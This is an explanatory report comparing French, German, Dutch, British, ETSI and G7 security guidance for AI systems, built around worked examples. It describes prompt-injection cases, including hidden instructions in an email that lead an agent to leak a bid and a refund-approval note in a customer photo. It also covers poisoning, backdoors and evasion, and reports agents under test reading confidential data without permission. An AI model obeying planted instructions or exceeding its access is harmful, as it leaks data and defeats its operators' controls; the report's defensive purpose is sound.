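Taken literally, the separation rules would require separate servers for training, deployment and production. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model should also be reserved for the AI system, because they may handle sensitive data that could leak to other applications. However, ANSSI allows models of equal sensitivity to share GPUs and accepts logical separation as the minimum for storage, where software keeps the data apart on shared equipment.

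Campus Cyber's guide describes separate servers for each phase as impossible within a corporate group because of the cost, and all its contributors had difficulty getting access to GPUs. The contributors included employees of BNP Paribas, EDF, Renault and Airbus, so a firm with 40 employees has little chance of affording separate servers.

Campus Cyber's main contribution is a set of weaker measures for organisations that cannot meet the full recommendation:

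| Recommendation | Fallback |
|---|---|
| GPUs reserved for the AI system | Separate the work virtually, or share GPUs among models of equal confidentiality |
| AI system isolated from other applications | Use containers, with the model in its own virtual machine |
| Sensitive systems in a public cloud that has SecNumCloud, ANSSI's security qualification | Choose among several clouds according to sensitivity, after checking the providers' security |
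| No automatic critical actions | Have a senior committee approve them |

The first three are reasonable compromises. The committee is less convincing because the guide does not specify whether members would approve each action or only the general practice. If they approved only the general practice of automatic payments, they would not stop an individual fraudulent one.

Campus Cyber also suggests differential privacy where a company cannot separate its servers. This is a poor substitute because it does not stop an intruder on a shared server from reaching the production system.

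The guide adds less elsewhere. For six recommendations, Campus Cyber calls ANSSI's text exhaustive and largely repeats it. It is more open about the difficulty of preventing side-channel attacks, in which an eavesdropper might, for example, reconstruct an encrypted answer from the length of each piece. The remedies include sending the pieces in groups and adding random padding, and Campus Cyber warns that its measures against these attacks are complex and costly.

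Neither guide includes prices or ranks the recommendations by value for money, which a small organisation needs most. The chatbot example suggests starting with correct access rights and human approval of actions, which prevent the worst outcomes of both attacks and require mostly staff time. Reserved GPUs would stop neither attack. A small firm that rents a finished model also does not need to build a training environment. It can test the chatbot on invented documents, so that an intruder in the test system finds nothing confidential.

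Separation matters more once an attacker has taken over the AI system. CERT-FR warns that without it, the attacker could damage connected systems and read the data the AI processes. However, as of February 2026, ANSSI knew of no incident of tampering with a generative model's training data. Such poisoning is hard to notice, so the lack of known incidents is weak reassurance, but the evidence for leaks through staff is much stronger. A small firm should therefore deal with leaks first.

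### Additions since 2024

ANSSI does not appear to have revised the guide. The current version on its website still has its original date, and CERT-FR was still referring readers to it in 2026. ANSSI has instead published supplements to the guide, first a 2024 paper on coding assistants and then *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (February 2025), an international risk analysis that it led.

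Two ANSSI supplements from autumn 2026 address subjects that the original guide treats only briefly. *Sécuriser un système IA agentique*, published on 30 October, is a short sheet of good practice on agents, which Campus Cyber's guide explicitly leaves out. *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, published on 17 November, covers how systems like the document chatbot access, select and use outside information. ANSSI notes that researchers and others have published attacks on the components of these systems, and that attackers have already used some of them.

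## The international risk analysis led by ANSSI

ANSSI published *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* on 7 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. It covers all kinds of AI and deals with whether to use AI for a task and how much to let it do alone. ANSSI's 2024 guide is for organisations that have already decided to build a generative AI system. The risk analysis takes up about two of the 2025 document's 13 pages, and most of the rest is guidelines, questions and a checklist.

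Five French public bodies contributed: the data protection authority CNIL, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, the defence ministry's AI agency, and a government centre of expertise on digital regulation.

### Who signed

Nineteen organisations from 18 other countries co-signed the analysis. Most are cybersecurity agencies, such as Germany's BSI, Italy's ACN and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Two are intelligence services, the Dutch AIVD and South Korea's NIS. The signatories also include India's incident response team (CERT-In), a Polish research institute and Malta's authority for digital innovation. Twelve of the 18 countries are in the EU, and the others are Britain, Canada, India, Norway, Singapore and South Korea.

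The most notable absence among the signatories is the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. ANSSI built the analysis on international guidelines that CISA and its British counterpart issued in 2023. ENISA and the agencies of 14 EU countries, including Spain and Sweden, did not sign either. ANSSI gave no reasons for the absences, and a missing signature need not mean disagreement.

Signing also committed the agencies to little. According to the disclaimer, the text is only meant to contribute to discussion, and the signatories accept no liability for its use. The long list of signatories shows that many agencies found the reasoning acceptable, but it isn't evidence that they had tested it.

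### From components to measures

The analysis begins with the computing capacity, models, software libraries and data that an AI system depends on. Different companies often supply these, and some protect themselves much better than others.

An attacker can use the same routes as against any other computer system, or one of three that are specific to AI: poisoning, evasion and extraction (recovering confidential data or model parameters from a trained system). ANSSI then described five risk scenarios and six guidelines for users, operators and developers. It did not link the guidelines to the scenarios, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

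| Scenario | How it could happen | ANSSI's judgement | Closest guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised hosting or administration | An attacker exploits an ordinary technical, organisational or human weakness | Plausible and critical | None, beyond the usual security advice |
| Supply-chain attack | The attacker gets in through a software library, a pre-trained model or a service provider | Could endanger the whole system | Map the suppliers, components and datasets |
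| Spread through connected systems | Indirect prompt injection makes a model leak data or run commands | Worse if the AI is connected to industrial equipment | Keep track of connections and allow only necessary ones |
| Human and organisational failures | Staff trust the AI too much, use unapproved tools or can no longer work without it | Worse in critical, highly automated work | Train staff and executives |
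| Malfunction in responses | An attacker corrupts a training database | Takes significant effort, but particularly dangerous in classifying medical or security images | Monitor the system continuously |

Digital Watch's *France’s ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems* calls the fourth scenario "long-term loss of control". ANSSI meant that after years of automation, a factory may have nobody left who can do the work by hand when the AI fails, whether or not an attacker caused the failure. The term does not refer here to an AI system that resists its operators.

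Despite its broader title, the fifth scenario covers only malfunctions caused by deliberately poisoned training data, even though models also give wrong answers without tampering. No scenario is devoted to evasion, unless indirect prompt injection counts as evasion.

### Likelihood and severity

ANSSI described likelihood and severity only in remarks such as "plausible and critical", without a scale or scores. Compromised hosting is high on both, so an organisation should deal with it early.

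Poisoning is less likely but can be just as harmful. ANSSI's press release *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) described a hypothetical attacker who poisons the video surveillance of a secure warehouse so that it treats anyone in a certain colour as harmless. This is close to ENISA's example of the camera and the T-shirt. Unlike ENISA, ANSSI also addressed the likelihood, saying that the attack would be particularly complex and need a great deal of preparation.

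ANSSI considered conventional attacks, such as taking over an administrator's account, the most credible threat to AI systems, and judged all three AI-specific routes less credible in the near future. That judgment seems too sweeping, because some of these routes are much easier than others. In ANSSI's own example of evasion, a criminal changes the details of a bank transfer so that a fraud detector lets it through. A fraudster can try this without breaking into the bank's systems, by sending small transfers and seeing which ones the bank blocks.

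### Matching autonomy to criticality

The most useful guideline is to adjust an AI system's autonomy to the risk analysis, business needs and how critical its actions are, with human approval where necessary.

Suppose an online shoe shop uses an assistant to approve refunds. The shop receives 10,000 requests a month, and fraudsters trick the assistant into approving one in a thousand. If the assistant can approve up to €50 per request on its own, the shop loses at most €500 a month. With a limit of €2,000, it could lose €20,000. The loss may be even greater, because a higher limit would attract more fraudsters. Greater autonomy can therefore raise both the likelihood and the severity of an attack.

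The shop can set this limit itself, but it cannot reliably stop prompt injection. The limit also reduces the damage from errors the model makes without any attack. ANSSI also warned that investigators often struggle to find out why an AI system went wrong. After a suspected attack, the shop might not know for weeks whether the assistant is safe to use again, and would need another way to pay refunds in the meantime.

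The joint checklist only recommends limiting critical actions without human control, while ANSSI's own guide, published ten months earlier in 2024, rules them out. ANSSI may have needed wording that all its partners could accept. The joint text also covers systems such as driverless cars, in which nobody can approve each action.

Staff who approve refunds may also rely too heavily on the AI, as in the fourth scenario. The shop could therefore send them only the larger refunds and include a few false claims to check that they still notice them.

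### The questions applied to a refund assistant

An appendix contains 13 questions for self-assessment. The shoe shop's assistant runs on a rented language model. It reads a customer's message and photos, looks up the order, applies the refund policy and instructs a payment service to pay. The shop might answer like this:

| Question, shortened | Answer |
|---|---|
| Have we defined and documented the purpose? | Yes: refunds under the written policy, with no discounts or goodwill payments |
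| Is the use lawful? | Lawyers still have to check consumer rights and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions |
| Who has access in each phase? | Developers, the model's provider, support staff and, through their messages, all customers |
| Does everyone have only the access they need? | No, the assistant's payment account can send any sum to any card |
| What does the system depend on? | The model, a cloud host, the order database, the payment service and a start-up that built the assistant |
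| Are the suppliers reputable and financially sound? | The start-up has money for one more year |
| Do they meet security standards? | The payment service does, but the start-up has no evidence |
| Do we need the cloud? | Yes, the shop can't run the model itself |
| Can we get our data back and leave? | The contract allows it, but the transfer would take three weeks |
| Could a malfunction endanger the business? | Yes, if the assistant approved every request over a busy weekend |
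| Is there basic security at every stage? | Not in testing, where developers use real customers' messages |
| Do we need to keep the model confidential? | Not the model, but its instructions reveal the shop's fraud checks |
| Have we built in protection for personal data? | No, the shop keeps customers' photos indefinitely |

The payment account is the most urgent problem. If the payment service only lets the assistant refund the original card, up to the price of the order, a fraudster can't use the assistant to empty the shop's account. The shop should also test with invented messages, delete old photos, and keep enough trained staff to process refunds by hand if the start-up fails.

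ANSSI set no pass mark, so the shop has to decide whether one year of funding is enough. That is acceptable for a self-assessment. A more serious problem is that none of the 13 questions covers how much the assistant may do alone or whether outsiders can give it text. The question about access comes closest, but a hurried manager would probably list only employees and suppliers. The shop could answer all 13 well and still run an assistant that acts on a note in a customer's photo reading "manager has approved this refund".

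The accompanying checklist of about 40 measures covers part of this gap. It includes filters for malicious instructions, rules for automated decisions and a way of working without AI. The shop should therefore use the questions together with the checklist and the guideline on autonomy.

### Attacks on AI systems

In its threat summary a year after the summit, CERT-FR separated attacks on AI systems from attacks that use AI. The following table sorts its evidence of attacks on AI systems under the five scenarios.

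| Scenario | Evidence from CERT-FR, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compromised hosting | No named attack on an AI system's servers, though criminals stole ChatGPT users' login details |
| Supply chain | Models that can install a backdoor on a user's computer when downloaded; malicious packages with names that models had invented |
| Connected systems | Possible flaws in the servers that connect models to tools and data, but no named incident |
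| Human failures | Samsung employees who disclosed confidential information |
| Malfunction through poisoning | No incident known to ANSSI |

This evidence supports the view that poisoning is less likely than more ordinary problems. It doesn't show that compromised hosting is the leading threat, although a break-in at a server running a model may be recorded as an ordinary break-in. The summary covers only generative AI, so it provides no evidence on the image classifiers in the fifth scenario.

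### Attacks that use AI

ANSSI and its partners deliberately left attackers' use of AI out of the five scenarios, but most of the named cases in CERT-FR's summary involve it. CERT-FR cited Google's finding that hackers had used its Gemini model in at least 20 operations linked to China, ten to Iran, nine to North Korea and three to Russia. Google also found a malicious program, Promptflux, with a function that uses Gemini to rewrite the program's code every hour to avoid detection.

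ANSSI's *Cyber Threat Overview 2025* (2026) described websites that hosted malicious code or collected technical data about visitors. The sites appeared to have been made with generative AI, because they contained passages unrelated to the rest of the text. Yet in February CERT-FR wrote that ANSSI knew of no cyberattack using AI against a French target. Presumably ANSSI did not count such websites as attacks, or the sites had no known French victims. ANSSI also had not identified any AI system that could carry out every stage of an attack by itself.

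Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) reports that several state-linked groups and criminals now use Artex, a set of AI agents for testing network security, to explore networks, attack passwords and search for vulnerabilities. Microsoft found that some of these attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. Attackers reportedly also used Artex against the European Commission, which confirmed an attack on 19 November.

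Tools like this make the first of the five scenarios more likely, even though they are not attacks on AI. They automate the search for ordinary weaknesses, which an attacker would use to get into the servers that host a model.

One recent case fits neither kind of attack. *Des agents IA ont accédé aux données confidentielles d'entreprises sans être détectés* (Loupia, 2026) describes AI agents under test that searched the systems of several organisations in India and read personal data and confidential documents. The organisations noticed nothing until the agents' suppliers alerted them. CERT-In, one of the co-signatories, blamed forgotten access rights and security flaws. In the five scenarios, the AI system belongs to the organisation at risk or is used by its staff. Here the agents came from outside, so an organisation that used no AI could also have been a victim.

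### Risk analysis and lists of controls

A high-level analysis is useful mainly because it can change the decision to automate. A shop that worked only from ANSSI's 35 technical recommendations might spend heavily on separate servers for an assistant that should never have had unlimited access to payments. The analysis also covers problems that technical controls can't fix, such as a supplier that goes bankrupt or staff who have forgotten how to do the work. And it is short enough to be read by a company's directors, who usually decide what to automate.

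Organisations can also use scenarios to rehearse for a crisis. On the last day of the summit, ANSSI and Campus Cyber ran a crisis exercise based on two compromises of an AI supply chain. More than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, along with 50 facilitators and observers (ANSSI, 2025). Such an exercise can show a company that nobody knows whom to call at the model's provider, which it may not discover by working through a checklist of controls.

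An engineer can't configure a system from the analysis. Its checklist includes "secure formats" for models but, unlike the 2024 guide, doesn't name any. Another item is to apply secure administration recommendations, which the engineer has to find elsewhere. An auditor would have similar trouble. Two people would agree on whether a company's administrators log in with two factors, but they could disagree about whether the company has integrated AI "thoughtfully" into a critical process.

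An organisation needs both, and must largely connect them itself. In France, the national gendarmerie and the AI association Hub France IA lead a working group that is trying to make this easier. It combines material from ANSSI, NIST, OWASP and MITRE (an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques) into a single procedure that runs from understanding an attack to managing the remaining risk.

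## Franco-German guidance on coding assistants and agents

ANSSI and BSI have written two joint papers on the secure use of large language models (LLMs). *AI Coding Assistants* (2024) is for managers and professional developers who use AI to write software. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* is for people who design or run any LLM-based system. Its subtitle, *Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems*, shows that it is meant to apply to agents.

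Both agencies released the first paper on 4 October 2024. ANSSI dates the second paper 11 August 2025 in its overview of its AI work but 12 May 2026 on the paper's own page. The later date may be when it updated the page.

### Leaks, errors and invented packages

A coding assistant sends parts of a company's code to whoever runs the model. Depending on the contract, the provider may use that code to train later models. The code may contain passwords or the keys that programs use to log in to other services, and configuration files can describe much of the company's network. ANSSI and BSI advise companies to ban the use of private accounts for work and to offer developers an approved alternative. This could be a business account with clear terms or an open model on the company's own servers.

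Generated code can also be wrong or insecure. ANSSI and BSI cite researchers at Purdue University who compared a model's answers to programming questions with those on a developer forum and found half of the model's answers incorrect. Researchers at New York University found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs that assistants wrote. When an assistant offered several versions, about 39% of its top suggestions were insecure, so choosing the top suggestion was barely safer. One cause is outdated code in the training data, which led assistants to suggest MD5, an insecure method, for protecting passwords.

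Coding assistants sometimes invent packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers download. In a study of 16 models, researchers generated 576,000 code samples that imported 2.23 million packages in total. Of those packages, 19.7% did not exist, although the rate varied greatly between models. Attackers can publish malicious code under the invented names.

These figures are too old to use as failure rates for 2026 assistants. The agencies also gave no comparable vulnerability rate for human programmers, which a manager would need to judge whether an assistant makes a team's code less secure. Their view that assistants had trouble with real problems in large codebases is out of date too, as DINUM's permissive rules on coding agents suggest.

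The guidance's warnings about attacks have held up better. Threat reports from CERT-FR and ENISA have since covered hidden instructions to coding assistants and malicious packages published under names the assistants made up.

Developers may trust coding assistants more than they should. ANSSI and BSI cite studies in which many developers considered the tools secure, and some bypassed security rules to use them. Beginners are especially at risk because a flawed answer is as well written as a good one. Experienced programmers may also gradually lose the skill to review code, so the agencies want companies to be able to keep working without the assistant.

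### Advice for managers and developers

ANSSI and BSI advise managers to analyse the risks, including how the company stores its passwords and keys, before introducing an assistant. They then recommend a trial with measurable goals, during which the company tracks figures such as the amount of new code and its security team's workload.

ANSSI and BSI also want testing and security teams to grow as developers produce more code, or to get similar help from AI. Suppose developers submit 100 changes a week and reviewers can check 120. If an assistant raises the number of changes to 200, the company has to increase its review capacity or leave 80 changes a week unchecked.

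The agencies ask developers to check generated code and "reproduce" it, which presumably means being able to follow it, since elsewhere they ask developers to review and understand the code. Before using an unfamiliar package, a developer should look at its age and how many people use it. The company can also allow only packages on an approved list and run development in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a malicious package can do. Labels on AI-generated code help testers and outside auditors decide where to look.

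The agencies place most of the responsibility for protecting against indirect prompt injection on providers. They advise customers to ask what protection the provider has built in and to keep secrets out of the prompt. This division of responsibility is fair because customers cannot redesign the product, but a small company may not be able to judge the provider's answer.

Checking an assistant's output takes time, and in 2024 ANSSI and BSI were not convinced that assistants saved time. In a survey by one assistant provider, developers who accepted more suggestions felt more productive, but another study found no significant time savings. The agencies called for independent research.

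ANSSI's guide from earlier that year advises against using AI to write whole functions for encryption or access rights, but the joint paper contains no such advice, even though one of its main examples of insecure code concerns passwords.

It also has only a short passage on extensions that can act on a developer's behalf, which advises companies to limit their use and examine how they interact with working systems. The second paper is about systems that can act in this way.

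### Zero trust for a language model

Under zero trust, a system does not trust any user, component or model output by default. The analyst John Kindervag presented the idea in 2010, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Versteckte Anweisung in der Kundenmail* (2026). A conventional office network checks people at login and then gives them access to much of what is inside. BSI instead assumes that an attacker has already got in, and it wants every person, device and program to have minimal rights, according to NKCS's *BSI Zero Trust position paper published*.

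This assumption suits language models well. Anyone who can give a model text to read may be able to redirect it, so an attacker may already control the model. Its output is best treated as a request that ordinary software checks before carrying it out.

ANSSI and BSI set out six principles, each with a description, risk scenarios and countermeasures, according to *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, slides by BSI official Kühn (2025). The failures and costs in this table are an interpretation.

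| Principle | Failure it limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | A user or agent reaches data or functions it does not need | Somebody has to set the rights for each task and keep them current |
| Input and output restrictions | Malicious instructions get in, or secrets get out | Delays, and false alarms that block honest messages |
| Sandboxing | Damage spreads from one component or user to others | More computing, and less convenient links between applications |
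| Monitoring, reporting and controlling | An attack or fault continues unnoticed | Staff to handle alarms, and logs that contain personal data |
| Threat intelligence | Defences fall behind new attacks | Specialist time, which small organisations lack |
| Awareness | Users believe or approve whatever the system produces | Regular training |

Authorisation and sandboxing are the most valuable defences against prompt injection because, unlike filters, they do not depend on recognising the attack. Monitoring often detects an attack only after the agent has acted. Threat intelligence and awareness are useful in almost any security programme but have little to do with zero trust in particular.

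ANSSI and BSI do not prescribe specific technologies, so an operator can adapt the principles to its existing systems. However, two operators with very different levels of protection could both claim to follow the principles.

Zero trust can also fall short if a company checks only who is logging in. An agent that reads a hidden instruction in a customer's email is still correctly logged in to its real account. IT Finanzmagazin therefore argues that zero trust must cover every tool call, or each request the agent makes to use another program.

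### An agent that handles email

Suppose an architect has an agent that reads her email, edits her calendar and sends files to clients and builders. She receives an email that looks like a meeting request but contains hidden text instructing the agent to send the firm's bid for a new school to an outside address and add a false appointment. The filter misses the hidden text, and the agent follows the instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of a similar attack, in which phishing emails contain instructions for agents that monitor a mailbox.

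If the agent uses the architect's own account, it can open whatever she can and write to anyone, so it can send out the bid within seconds. A standing instruction never to send bids may not prevent this, because the model can follow the hidden text instead. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that Amazon's cloud business AWS and the security training company SANS regard such instructions as suggestions. They consider the real control to be "default-deny", where software refuses anything not expressly allowed.

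Now suppose the agent has its own account with narrow rights, which the file, mail and calendar programs enforce.

| What the agent tries | Its rights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the bid | It can read only the folders of projects under construction | The file server refuses |
| Send a floor plan to the outside address instead | It can send a project's files only to addresses on that project's list | The mail program asks the architect, who does not know the address |
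| Add the false appointment | It can add provisional entries, but cannot delete entries or invite outsiders | It succeeds, and the architect has to notice |
| Describe the email as an ordinary meeting request | No rule applies | It succeeds |

In this example, the attacker fully controls the model's behaviour but can only create a false appointment and a misleading summary. If the filter stops 98 of 100 such emails, the agent's rights determine whether the other two waste a few minutes of the firm's time or lose it a contract.

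The refusals also make the attack easier to detect. An agent processing a meeting request has no reason to open a bid, so if it tries, the monitoring software could suspend it and alert someone.

An attacker who has taken over a builder's mailbox can still write from an approved address and might obtain more files from that builder's project, though not from others. The restrictions are also inconvenient, because the agent cannot help with bids and somebody has to update the address list whenever a new subcontractor joins. After a few busy weeks, the architect may be tempted to give the agent access to everything.

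### Guidance on agents in 2026

ANSSI wrote its October 2026 sheet on agents mainly for security managers, architects and other specialists. The sheet belongs to a series that summarises key practices and refers readers to longer guides. ANSSI may update these sheets in response to experience and changes in threats or technology.

In July, ENISA advised protecting the browsers in which agents operate. Limits on the firm's own file server would not stop an agent in the architect's browser from using every website she is logged in to, including her bank.

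BSI had already addressed agents in its November 2025 paper on evasion. According to The Decoder, the agency considers agents especially at risk. Paganini reports that BSI recommends zero trust, filters and monitoring for unusual behaviour. BSI expects these measures to make attacks harder and less harmful.

A researcher at Cyberagentur, a German government agency that funds cybersecurity research, argues that because agents can trigger actions, organisations must treat them as security-critical from the outset. This is a sensible starting point, but an agent that can only add provisional calendar entries needs less protection than one that pays invoices.

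### Autonomy and approval

An agent that asks permission for everything saves little work. If the architect's agent takes 150 actions a day and she needs 20 seconds to check each one, she spends 50 minutes a day on approvals. She would probably soon stop reading the requests.

ANSSI and BSI recommend human supervision of critical decisions, in line with ANSSI's 2024 guide, and Kühn advises against fully autonomous operation without human oversight. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as able to automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks.

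The operator still has to decide which actions are critical. In the architect's case, two useful tests are whether she can undo the action and whether it sends information outside the firm. Moving an internal meeting needs no approval, but sending a drawing to an unknown address does. If only six of the 150 actions need her approval, she spends two minutes a day on them. The agent also needs a limit on how many changes it can make, because moving 40 meetings could disrupt her week even if moving one is harmless.

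The mail program should generate the approval request and show the actual file and the recipient's address. If the agent wrote the request, a hijacked agent could describe the bid as a floor plan.

A developer who had to confirm every command from a coding agent would be interrupted constantly. It is more convenient to let the agent write and test code freely in a sandbox without passwords or access to working systems, and have the developer review the result before it enters the shared codebase. ANSSI and BSI recommended both sandboxing and review in their 2024 paper. But an agent can produce a very large change in an hour, and somebody still has to read it, so the company may run short of reviewers, as the two agencies warned.

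## Dutch, British and other joint guidance

Dutch and British agencies started with short lists of principles for securing any AI system. The British list has since become a European standard with numbered requirements.

### The Dutch brochure

A unit of the Dutch intelligence service AIVD helps the government, vital sectors and companies protect sensitive information from foreign states. In February 2023 the unit published a brochure, *AI-systemen*, which sorts attacks on AI systems into five classes. An English web page, *AI systems* (2023), summarises the classes.

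| Class | What the attacker does | AIVD's example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Changes the data, algorithm or model so that it stops working properly | A spam filter that accepts malicious links |
| Input (evasion) | Alters the input to a working system | A sticky note on a road sign |
| Backdoor | Builds in a hidden rule for particular inputs | A number-plate reader that ignores a gang's marked plates |
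| Reverse engineering and inversion | Works out how a model functions, or reconstructs its training data | Copying a model through many queries, then practising attacks on the copy |
| Inference | Finds out whether certain information was in the training data | Checking whether a face recognition model trained on someone's photo |

ENISA's 2021 report does not list backdoors as a separate threat. AIVD, with good reason, listed them separately from other poisoning attacks. It warned that a well-made backdoor is very hard or even impossible to find and can survive further training.

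The classes still overlap. Poisoned data is one way to plant a backdoor, and AIVD's description of inference includes recovering a person's missing bank account number, which is close to inversion. AIVD also stated that poisoning requires write access to the victim's data, which leaves out attackers who put false pages on the public web for developers to collect.

The brochure doesn't cover prompt injection. Researchers first reported the indirect form of this attack that same month. AIVD and RDI, the Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure, later published a follow-up on generative AI.

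AIVD's five principles are to keep data quality in order, validate data, consider the supply chain, make the model robust and make it auditable. On validation, it warned that an outside supplier may start labelling data differently, which makes the customer's model less accurate, so the customer should keep checking. For robustness, it suggested adversarial training, limits on the number of queries and simulated attacks. If a model is auditable, its owner can discover, for instance, that it is really responding to a watermark on the pictures when it is meant to recognise horses.

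AIVD chose not to write a checklist because people who complete one may think they have finished. It wanted AI specialists and security specialists to discuss the principles together. This approach is more useful to a team that builds its own model than to a buyer, who can't easily write "keep your data quality in order" into a contract.

### The 2023 international guidelines

In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US agency CISA published NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with 21 other agencies. The signatories came from 18 countries. Seventeen companies and research groups contributed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. According to NCSC, its chief executive, Lindy Cameron, had warned in June 2023 against adding security to AI systems as an afterthought.

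The text has 17 guidelines in four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Each is worded as if the organisation already follows it, for example "You model the threats to your system", so a manager can agree with it without having any evidence that it is true.

Most importantly, NCSC and its partners argued that the provider of an AI component should take responsibility for its users' security, because users usually lack the information or expertise to judge the risks. The provider should make the safest settings the default and supply good audit logs at no extra charge. If it can't remove a risk, it should tell customers that they are accepting it and explain how to use the component safely.

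"Provider" here includes anyone who puts an AI system into service under their own name, so the online shoe shop with the refund assistant would probably be both a customer of the model's provider and a provider to its own shoppers.

### From British code to European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) turned the guidelines into 13 principles with detailed provisions. The code is voluntary, and the government intended it from the start as the basis for an international standard. In a consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

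The standards body ETSI published the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It adopted a revised version as the European standard EN 304 223 on 8 December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gave countries until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

ETSI changed little of substance. It even kept the British definition of "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, which looks like a mistake.

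The standard does not bind companies unless a contract or law refers to it. It is separate from prEN 18282, the draft CEN-CENELEC is preparing for the AI Act.

ETSI assigns most duties to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control who may use the data and protect its integrity. One company can belong to all three. The last two columns of the table show how many provisions contain at least one "shall", which marks a requirement, and how many contain only "should", which marks a recommendation.

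| Stage | Principle | Main responsibility | "Shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Developers, operators, custodians | 4 | 1 |
| | 2. Design for security as well as performance | Developers, operators | 8 | 1 |
| | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators | 5 | 2 |
| | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators | 1 | 4 |
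| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, custodians | 6 | 1 |
| | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators | 5 | 1 |
| | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, custodians | 6 | 0 |
| | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | 3 | 3 |
| | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Inform and support users | Not stated, but mostly operators | 4 | 1 |
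| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates | Developers, operators | 2 | 2 |
| | 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, operators | 2 | 0 |

ETSI includes an end-of-life stage, which ENISA's 2020 lifecycle lacks. At this stage, whoever retires a system must securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

The split between requirements ("shall") and recommendations ("should") matters more than the list of principles. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse the logs, so a company could meet the standard without reading them until after an attack. Developers must also test a system before release, but using independent testers is optional.

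ETSI goes too far in requiring developers and operators to design and implement systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", because researchers have repeatedly broken published defences. Elsewhere ETSI acknowledges that AI systems still carry a higher level of risk even with controls. An auditor would presumably have to read the requirement as a duty to make reasonable efforts.

### Following the record of training data

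The duty to record where training data came from shows how the British texts became more specific. In 2023, NCSC and its partners only included the sources of training data in a list of things to document. The UK government added two provisions for public data, which ETSI kept almost word for word:

- Developers shall document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how the model uses it.
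- The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection.

This is because developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Suppose somebody reports that an attacker controlled a recipe website from 3 to 9 March and filled it with poisoned text. A developer with complete records finds 300 pages from that site, collected on 6 March, and knows that the model may have a backdoor. Without the dates, the developer can't tell whether it collected the pages before or during the attack.

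The British government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, to write examples for each provision. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, gives four for this one:

| Organisation | What it could record |
|---|---|
| Company that builds a chatbot on a rented model | Web addresses and times for all data the chatbot retrieves |
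| Software firm that trains a fraud detector | Web addresses and dates for public data, and supplier contacts for purchased data |
| Provider of a large language model | The collection programs used, times and known poisoning risks |
| Small organisation with an open model | A form that contributors must fill in whenever they add data |

These are suggestions, and a company can meet the provision in other ways. ETSI adapted the guide into its *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

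An auditor could test such records by picking 100 documents at random from the training data and asking for the source and time of each. But recording the times is only recommended, so a developer might meet the requirement with a general statement that it collected public web pages for initial training. Sotiropoulos did not cover how to check compliance, which ETSI addresses in a separate specification, TS 104 216.

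Even complete records of each page's address and collection time don't prove what the model learned, because a website can send a data collector different text from what other visitors see. Keeping a copy of each page would help with this, but the records would still be of no use against poisoning that nobody reports.

### The G7's bill of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. When researchers find a flaw in a software library, a company can search its SBOMs to see which of its products use that library. Sotiropoulos noted that SBOMs covered libraries but not models or datasets.

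The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have tried to close that gap. They outlined a software bill of materials for AI in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 minimum elements for it, grouped into seven clusters. ANSSI presents the document on its website and congratulates Italy's ACN and Germany's BSI for leading the work (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The last column of this table is an interpretation.

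| Cluster | Elements | Examples | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author, date and signature of the list | Spotting a forged or outdated list |
| System | 9 | Components, data flows, outside services | Finding routes by which data could leak |
| Models | 13 | Producer, hash, earlier models it derives from | Swapped files, inherited backdoors |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, hash, sensitivity | Tracing poisoned data, judging what a model could reveal |
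| Infrastructure | 2 | Libraries, link to a hardware list | Vulnerable or malicious packages |
| Security | 4 | Controls, certificates, known vulnerabilities | Comparing suppliers |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Robustness measures, uptime | Comparing reliability |

The information on earlier models is especially useful because it lets a company check whether its model descends from a public one in which researchers have found a backdoor. If a company's chatbot uses a public model that another firm adapted, the company may not otherwise know which model it came from. AIVD warns that backdoors can survive further training, so the adapted model could still contain one.

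A company that rents a model benefits less, because whoever compiles the list marks the hash "unknown" if they can't access the model file. The working group also allows links to documentation for several elements, and a program can't search a linked PDF as easily as a table field.

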